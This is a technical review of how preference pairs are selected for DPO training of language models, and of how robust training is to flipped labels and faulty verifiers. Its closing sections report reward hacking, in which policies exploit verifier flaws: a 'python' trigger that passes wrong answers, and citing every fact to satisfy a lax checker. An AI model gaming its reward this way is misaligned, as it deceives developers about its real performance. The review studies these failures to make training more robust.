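A signal can rank any number of responses to a prompt, but a preference pair uses only two. Five responses form 10 possible pairs, and 200 responses form 19,900. Most pipelines take the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* still does this, with four responses per prompt.

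When a signal only marks responses right or wrong, developers draw from each group at random or, like Guo and colleagues, take the first wrong responses the model wrote. Others use more than one pair per prompt. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models for reading text in documents, starts with all ten pairs among five responses and filters them by quality and score gap.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gives the widest margin, so a small scoring error is unlikely to reverse the label. This rule works well with about five responses per prompt, but not with hundreds.

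### Highest against lowest

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest on two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using the reward model ArmoRM to score the responses. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%. After DPO on these pairs, its win rate rose to 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

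To find out why, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt and picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models, using 200 responses per prompt. They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt, and the table shows the length-controlled win rates from that run.

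| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should score near μ − 2σ. The table supports a looser rule, that the rejected response should be neither the very worst nor a good one. When the chosen response had the highest score, rejected responses anywhere from μ − 2σ to the mean gave results within a point of each other, and AlpacaEval's 805 questions are too few to detect such small differences reliably.

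If scores follow a normal distribution, about one response in 44 falls below μ − 2σ, and the worst of 400 lies about 3σ below the mean. A response that bad may be broken in a way that the policy almost never repeats, so learning to avoid it brings little benefit. The training loss fits this explanation, since it fell furthest on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which suggests that the policy could easily tell them apart.

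The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that the DPO loss saturates as the difference in reward grows. But the loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores. It depends on the implicit reward gap h, which starts at 0 for every pair if the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The argument can therefore hold only indirectly, if h grows fastest on the pairs whose reward model scores differ most.

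Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the responses as the chosen response and the worst of five randomly selected ones as the rejected response. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution it lies only about 1.2σ below the mean on average, but the table suggests that the difference matters little. With this rule, three of the four models kept improving up to 200 responses per prompt, and the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, improved up to 100.

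The gain may not justify generating 400 responses per prompt. With that many, the paper's best result for comparison with earlier work is 49.1%. Meng, Xia and Chen had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with the usual method of pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of five responses, although Xiao and colleagues' own run with five responses reached only 45.2%.

The very worst outputs can also be a reasonable choice for the rejected response when the aim is to remove a particular failure. The *DharmaOCR* pipeline deliberately kept degenerate text among its rejected responses.

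### How much the chosen response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. They start by working out which policy minimises the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r. For any two texts a and b, the data contains "a over b" with a frequency proportional to π_c(a)π_r(b), and "b over a" with a frequency proportional to π_c(b)π_r(a). The loss is lowest when the policy's implicit preferences match these frequencies, which gives

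$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by 2 when β = 1 and by 1,024 when β = 0.1.

Pan and colleagues note that if β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_c, so the policy just imitates the chosen responses. They also note that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar policies if they differ only in texts that rarely appear among the chosen ones. But the formula depends on the distributions of both chosen and rejected responses, and with the usual values of β, around 0.1 or less, the policy can go well beyond imitation. The case for the chosen response therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

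For these, the team collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then ran DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly trained Llama model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two sets of prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
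| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one added 10.7 points, while replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one added only 2.9.

Improving the chosen response also widens the margin, so the team ran further tests to separate the two effects. With the chosen responses held fixed, widening the average margin from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 on another set added 0.8. With the margin held at about 3.5, improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points. The effect was much smaller on some other benchmarks. In the UltraFeedback runs, improving the chosen response from low to best raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 79.3%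 to 80.4%.

These results conflict less with *Finding the Sweet Spot* than they seem to. Both teams found that improving the chosen response helps when the rejected response is reasonable. Pan and colleagues went no lower than the worst of five responses, which is close to what Xiao and colleagues recommend, and did not test the extreme failures that appear among hundreds of samples.

The results differ more when both responses are good. Performance fell by 3 points when Pan and colleagues rejected the second-best response, but by about 20 when Xiao and colleagues rejected one at μ + 2σ. The source of the responses may explain this. Pan and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets and other models, so the policy could learn something from the chosen response. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the policy generated both responses, and training pushed it away from some of its best ones.

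Pan and colleagues also studied an extreme case, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are random samples from the current policy. The gradient of the log-probability averages to exactly zero over a policy's own samples, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The push away from the rejected responses therefore mostly cancels out, and for small β DPO comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and fine-tuning reached 35.8%.

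In the mathematics experiments of Pang and colleagues, by contrast, DPO with the extra likelihood term clearly beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses, although plain DPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning. These experiments used an answer key to select wrong responses as the rejected ones, rather than picking them at random. The policy had also generated most of the chosen responses itself, so it learned less from imitating them.

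### Two weak responses

The chosen response doesn't have to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy can learn a lot from two responses that are both worse than its own. In their simplest experiment, they measured quality only by the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training.

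| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards three headings, fewer than it wrote before. DPO taught it to write far more headings than anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that isn't in the data, but this result shows that real networks don't behave that way. An update on one text also changes the probabilities of similar texts.

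In a more realistic test, the team trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen2.5-3B's responses to Qwen2.5-1.5B's. They always labelled the larger model's response as chosen, without grading any responses. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training | 57.2 |
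| DPO, Qwen 1.5B chosen over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B chosen over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| DPO, official Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The official data used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 of grading by GPT-4o. When the team had GPT-4o relabel their own pairs, its labels matched 80.5% of the original ones, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o had rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered until it reached roughly the policy's own level, and very little after that. Two combinations, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. The researchers suspect that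 when both responses are much better than the policy's own, training can make good behaviour less likely.

They also prove that learning from weak pairs is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each model there is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. A student with cosine α₀ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, with cosine α_c, over those of a weaker teacher, with cosine α_r. The useful part of the update is proportional to

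$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are weak. For example, teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, which are right 67% and 60% of the time, can improve a student with a cosine of 0.6, which is right 70% of the time. The teachers' errors also affect the student, but in a high-dimensional space they rarely line up with the student's errors. Training still has to stop before the student learns too many of them.

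Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both found that low-quality chosen responses limit the gain, but they disagree about how much it helps to keep improving those responses. The starting model doesn't explain the disagreement, since both used the same Tülu model. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, many of them tests of knowledge and reasoning, while Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the whole answer. Perhaps raising the quality of chosen responses mainly improves the qualities that such a judge notices, like style and completeness.

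Developers have also used the idea at full scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a reasoning model that got worse when fine-tuned further on responses from Qwen3-32B. The same responses became useful as the chosen responses in preference pairs, with much worse responses as the rejected ones.

A large difference in model size isn't always enough, though. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports DPO experiments on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which averaged 40.2% on seven benchmarks before training. A mixed preference dataset raised the average by 3.2 points. Pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised it by only 0.2 points, and pairs from the 32B and 1B OLMo 2 models raised it by 1.3. When all the pairs come from the same two models, the models' habitual differences in style appear in every pair, along with any difference in quality.

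### Wide contrast or small difference

Two responses with very different scores usually differ in many other ways too. One approach is therefore to look for pairs that differ a lot in quality but little in everything else. *DCRM* measures this with a ratio, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here Δr is the score margin and σ is the logistic function. The edit distance e is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The last term, p, is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two responses.

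Suppose one pair has a margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 50. Its DCRM is 0.010/351, or about 0.000028. Another pair has a margin of 0.03, but distances of 100 and 20. Its DCRM is 0.0075/121, or about 0.000062, so the rule selects it despite the smaller margin.

Across a range of training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the margin alone, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference, so the full formula predicted improvement only slightly better than the log-probability difference did.

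Selecting pairs by DCRM gave mixed results. Among five responses from the policy, taking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest margin raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's length-controlled win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%, but made no difference for LLaMA-2-7B. Selecting similar responses while ignoring the margin did clearly worse, giving LLaMA-2-7B a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full formula and 12.6% before training.

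*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also favours close comparisons, but measures closeness by score. The method, which uses its own variant of the loss, samples rejected responses with a probability that grows exponentially with their reward, so it favours those that score nearly as well as the chosen one. If three equally common candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The aim is to teach the model to refuse harmful responses that otherwise look good. The trained models separated preferred from dispreferred responses by a reward margin 89% larger than with other methods. This is evidence that they discriminate better between responses, but the responses they wrote themselves earned about the same reward as with other methods.

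Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, tried to settle the question mathematically. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model and ask where the rejected ones should come from if DPO is to produce a given target policy π*:

$$\pi_r(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

This is the formula from Pan and colleagues, solved for the rejected distribution. Responses that the target policy should write more often than the reference model does need to be rarer among the rejected responses, and those it should write less often need to be more common. Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the target probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. With β = 1, the ideal rejected responses contain the three answers in shares of 30%, 37% and 33%. With β = 0.1, the shares are 48%, 31%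 and 21%, almost the same as in the reference model.

In this account, how often each kind of response appears as the chosen or the rejected one across the whole dataset matters, not how much the two responses in each pair differ. Won and colleagues confirmed the formula on small artificial policies with known targets. A developer can't apply it directly because it requires the target policy's probabilities, which training is supposed to find.

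### Pairs that a model finds hard

The two responses in a pair can also be close in the implicit rewards a model gives them, even when the signal scores one much higher. Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap h. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after DPO on four datasets.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with smallest h |
|---|---|---|---|
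| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The random 10% did nearly as well as the full data, and beat it on Skywork, so most of the saving comes from using fewer pairs, however they are chosen. Selecting pairs by h added about one point over random selection. This gain is within the noise for any single dataset, but h did better in all four.

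The reason for the gain is less clear. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a small h produce larger gradients, but they calculated h with two other models rather than the policy they then trained. When that policy starts as a copy of its reference model, every pair initially has the same gradient weight. A small or negative h can also mean that the label is wrong. The method ranks pairs by the signed value of h, so it keeps those where h most strongly contradicts the label.

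*Less is More* (2025) instead recommends a filter that gives low priority to a pair if any source, either an external reward model or the implicit reward, gives it a small margin. The two kinds of margin were only weakly correlated in the paper's analysis, so a pair with a large margin under a reward model can have a small one under the implicit reward.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measures. It favors pairs whose score margin is large compared with the policy's current implicit gap, so the scores differ clearly in a way the policy hasn't yet learned. In the paper's experiments, this selected better data than either measure alone. The compromise makes sense because a wide score margin gives some protection against wrong labels, provided the reward model is reliable.

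### The policy's own responses or borrowed ones

*DCRM* also compared different sources of responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after DPO on the same prompts.

| Source of the pairs | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The policy itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 19.4% |
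| One each from Gemma and Mistral, reward model labels | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One each from Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

On-policy pairs were the best for LLaMA-2-7B by a wide margin, but pairs written by Gemma were slightly better for LLaMA-3.2-1B. The mixed pairs did worse than most of the others, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the single-source pairs were the best and worst of five responses, while the mixed pairs used only one response from each model.

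The last row seems to contradict Geng and colleagues, who also labelled pairs by model and got excellent results. Their two models came from the same family, so they probably wrote in similar styles. Gemma and Mistral differ more in style. For example, *DCRM* reports that Gemma used more emojis. The fixed labels also often conflicted with the reward model's scores, since only about 70% of the responses it preferred came from Gemma. Labelling by model therefore seems safest with a large and a small model from the same family.

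A small share of on-policy responses may be enough. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy by adding rejected responses from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The first gain, of 4.9 points, was larger than any they got from changing the quality of the rejected response, so who wrote the rejected response may matter more than how low it scored, because a policy learns more from its own mistakes. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

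### Choosing pairs before labelling them

The methods so far score every response before choosing a pair. This is affordable with a small reward model but not with human labellers, and it can also be expensive with a slow judge. In those cases, it may be better to generate many responses and label only the most informative pairs.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out which pairs those are. Their measure of success is J, the average reward minus the penalty for straying from the reference model. With n labelled pairs and under a set of idealised assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

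$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}_n) \le \frac{C}{n}\, \text{tr}\big(I\, \Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix Σ measures how much information the selected pairs give about each direction in which the policy's parameters could change, and the matrix I measures how much each direction affects the policy's behaviour. Σ† is the inverse of Σ, ignoring directions that no comparison can give information about, and C is a constant. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same trace, so no other method of learning from these pairs could do much better.

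Suppose two independent directions have importances of 1 and 4, and each pair gives information about only one of them. If a fraction s of the labels goes to the less important direction, the trace is 1/s + 4/(1 − s). An even split gives a trace of 10. The best split gives one third of the labels to the less important direction, for a trace of 9. Giving the more important direction only 10% of the labels raises the trace to about 41. Neglecting an important direction therefore raises the trace much more than a small departure from the best split does.

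The exact solution depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the reference model instead. They prove that this works well if the reference model is close to the best policy. In simulations, their selection left a gap 4% to 44% smaller than that of an earlier method called Dope. It also beat arbitrary pairs when they trained GPT-2-large on film reviews and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Both models are small and old, and arbitrary pairs are a weak baseline.

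*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports less success with more modern models. Its experiments used online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses at every step and a judge labels only some of the possible pairs. They compared picking pairs at random with active preference learning, which used the policy's uncertainty and then favoured pairs with a large implicit reward gap. With the same number of labels, random selection was hard to beat.

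## How many wrong labels can the training bear?

Every rule for picking pairs relies on the signal to mark the better response as chosen, but every signal sometimes gets this wrong. Training can tolerate a fairly large share of wrong labels if the errors are random. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the policy can learn the pattern.

### From verifier errors to wrong pairs

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p = 0.2 on each try. The verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses (false positives) and rejects 10% of right ones (false negatives). Out of 1,000 responses, 200 are right, and the verifier accepts 180 of those. It also accepts 40 of the 800 wrong ones. So 82% of the accepted responses are right (180 of 220), and 97% of the rejected responses are wrong (760 of 780).

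If the pipeline draws the chosen response from the accepted ones and independently draws the rejected response from the others, about 80% of pairs (0.82 × 0.97) have the right order. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate p | Right order | Reversed | Two wrong answers | Two right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 17.7% | 2.1% |
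| 50% | 85.7% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 29.2% |
| 98% | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 83.7% |

Reversed pairs are very rare because the verifier must both accept a wrong answer and reject a right one. On hard problems, most bad pairs contain two wrong answers. When only 2% of responses are right (p = 0.02), only 27% of accepted responses are right. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 79%, so a strict verifier matters most on hard problems.

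A reversed pair trains the policy to prefer the worse answer, which cancels out a correct pair of the same kind. When both answers are wrong, the policy learns whatever made the verifier accept one of them. If the verifier accepts wrong answers by chance, these pairs mostly cancel out, but the policy learns any bias that recurs. When both answers are right, the policy usually learns to use the notation that the verifier recognises.

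### More samples, more false positives

Sampling more responses per prompt produces pairs for harder problems, where false positives make up more of the accepted responses. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, analysed this for DPO on mathematics. If the verifier accepts every right answer and a share ε of wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted responses that are wrong:

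$$\Psi = \frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

When only one of N responses passes, the simplest estimate of the pass rate is 1/N. With ε = 5%, Ψ is then 5% for N = 2, 37% for N = 8 and 79% for N = 16. The estimate is crude because one pass in 16 can be bad luck on an easier problem.

Human checkers also found that false positives made up a larger share of accepted solutions when prompts needed more attempts to give a usable pair. The rate was 28% for prompts that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. These rates are far higher than usual for checking mathematical answers, probably because they include solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the same kind of sample, the rates were only 7%, 10% and 13%.

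The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after repeated rounds of DPO.

| Responses per prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 17.9% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 20.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| 16 | 20.7% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| PACE (2 or 3) | 22.2% | 57.5% | 57.6% |

Going from 2 to 16 responses took five to six times as long and gained at most about a point. Rao and colleagues propose PACE, a method that samples two responses. If both are wrong, it shows the model one failed attempt along with the right answer and asks for a correction. It then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can recover the right answer from the remaining steps. The correction becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt becomes the rejected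 one.

It's less clear that false positives explain the poor returns. When every Llama run used 5,000 pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for all four sample sizes, so pairs from larger samples did no visible harm. With Qwen3-0.6B in a mode without long reasoning, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% with 2 responses to 36.3% with 16, while PACE reached only 34.1%.

Rao and colleagues also replaced 20% of the answers in the key with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds.

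| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Found a response matching the false "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 responses | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| DPO, 16 responses | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The last column presumably counts only the corrupted problems. Larger samples contained more responses that matched a false key. But the run with 2 responses, which matched the fewest false answers, did worst and finished far behind the run with 16. Rao and colleagues attribute its poor result to a shortage of pairs, yet 2 responses per prompt were enough when the key was correct. PACE finished best, though it led the run with 16 responses by only 1.3 points.

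### What flipped labels do to the DPO loss

Suppose a pair recurs in the data and a share e of its labels are flipped. Let h be the implicit reward gap in favour of the response that is really better. As in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, the average loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the two possible labels:

$$L(h) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(h) - e\log\sigma(-h)$$

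Its derivative is σ(h) − (1 − e), which is zero when σ(h) = 1 − e. Since h is β times the log-ratio difference (how much further the policy favours the better response than the reference model does), the loss is lowest at

$$h^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}, \qquad \text{log-ratio difference} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With β = 0.1, the log-ratio difference that minimizes DPO's loss is infinite when no labels are flipped, 46 when 1% are flipped, 22 at 10%, 8.5 at 30% and 0 at 50%. A few random flips therefore limit how large DPO makes this difference, much as IPO does by design.

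At the start of training, all copies of the pair have equal weight, so each flipped copy cancels one correct copy. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, 1 − 2e of the original push remains, or 40% when e = 0.3. Later in training, the flipped copies gain weight. At e = 0.1 and h = 2.2, a correct copy has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped copy has a weight of 0.9, so one flipped copy cancels nine correct ones.

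Most pairs in real data occur only once, so this balance depends on the policy treating similar pairs alike. If the policy instead memorises a pair with a flipped label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy moves further in the wrong direction.

### DPO on flipped labels, and losses meant to tolerate them

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped a random share of about 20,000 UltraFeedback labels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of several losses. They used a reward model to compare each resulting model with one trained by DPO on the original labels. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs. A win rate of 50% means the model did as well as DPO without added label errors.

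| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Plain DPO got steadily worse but didn't collapse. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), its win rate on GSM8K fell from 58.7% to 56.2%, 47.6% and then 42.1% at the same flip rates. The paper's own method, which gives uncertain pairs less weight, fell from 62.8% to 51.3%.

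cDPO and rDPO both need an estimate ε of the flip rate, and Luo and colleagues gave them the true one. cDPO smooths the labels, treating each as wrong with probability ε. If the labels really are wrong at that rate, the two effects add up. With 30% flips, the loss behaves as though 42% were flipped, and the initial push drops from 40% of its clean size to 16%. This may explain why cDPO did worse than doing nothing.

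rDPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced, subtracts the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, where c ≻ r means that the label is taken as it stands and r ≻ c that it is reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(c \succ r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(r \succ c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

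Averaged over many labels, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels, but it has higher variance. The losses for the given and flipped labels have weights of 1.125 and −0.125 at ε = 0.1, and 1.75 and −0.75 at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5 the loss is undefined because the denominator is zero. In the original paper's experiments, rDPO also beat both DPO and cDPO.

The other two losses estimate which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's implicit reward gap with the running average and then mixes three treatments: trusting the label, reversing it, and treating the pair as a tie. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ ignores the pair, and 0 reverses its label. The weight stays at 1 for most pairs and falls only where the policy strongly contradicts the label.

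Both methods look almost immune to flipped labels, but they also beat DPO when no labels are flipped, so part of their advantage must come from something else. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, while RW-DPO put 26% to 51% of its correction on them, depending on the flip rate. Yet the two methods had nearly the same win rates. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own experiments. With 20% of labels corrupted, the score for separating flipped pairs from the rest was 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

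Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and correct labels are equally likely and the true gap is h, even the best test for flipped labels misjudges a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|h|). This probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Flipped labels are therefore very hard to find on close pairs, though they probably also harm training less there.

Other losses have done less well. Cho and colleagues trained models with six of them after flipping 30% of the labels, then compared each model on 80 prompts with DPO trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO won 62% of its comparisons, ROPO, which discards suspicious pairs, won 57%, and the other four won between 27% and 39%. These four included Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced specifically for flipped pairs.

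*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* replaces each preference label with a probability and trains against the worst case within a range around it. On UltraFeedback, this method did slightly worse than DPO when 30% of the labels were flipped (33% to 35%, against 36%) and slightly better when 60% were (28% to 29%, against 27%). At 60%, most labels are wrong, which cannot be detected with any loss function without outside information.

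PLC-DPO's treatment of ties may help with pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. This suggests that such pairs hurt plain DPO, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

### Random errors and learnable ones

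Reinforcement learning has a similar rule for random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, most of them on training with GRPO and similar methods. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a false positive rate a and a false negative rate b. Wrong responses then earn a on average and right ones earn 1 − b, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

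$$J = 1 - a - b$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so this difference drives learning. With the 5% and 10% error rates from the first example, J is 0.85. Wrong labels scale the signal from preference pairs by the same factor. For one right and one wrong response, the chance that the labels order them correctly minus the chance that they reverse them is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which also equals 1 − a − b.

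As long as J is positive, random errors should mainly slow learning. In one experiment from the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped and 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a programming task with J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, against 20.8 without errors.

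A systematic error depends on some property of the response, and the policy can learn to produce that property. In arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi discuss, the word "python" could make the verifier accept a wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening the response with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

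Wrong answer keys are a milder case, since the policy can't change them. When researchers replaced 10% of the keys with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. It fell by 9.8 points when they replaced all the keys. Corrections that assume random errors didn't help, even when they used the true error rates.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the same problem with preference labels. They fitted a simple linear model to pairs and measured the angle between the preference it learned and the true one. With the DPO loss, the average angle error was 0.38 when labels were flipped at random and 0.59 when the flips were tied to an irrelevant feature. rDPO, which corrects the strength of the learned preference but not its direction, left both figures practically unchanged. RW-DPO did best on the second kind of flip, but reduced the error only to 0.57.

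*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a verifier ranks the worse of two texts higher, which is the error that matters for a preference pair. The paper's training runs used reinforcement learning, on a task where a program could compute each response's true quality. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions made by access-control rules by citing the facts behind them. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score from 0.73 to 0.87.

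One faulty verifier checked whether the cited facts were sufficient but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher in 21% of comparisons. The model learned to cite almost everything, and its true score fell to 0.67 in one run and 0.64 in another. Another verifier, with an outdated copy of the rules, gave explanations scores that were much too low but mostly in the right order, and it did no measurable harm.

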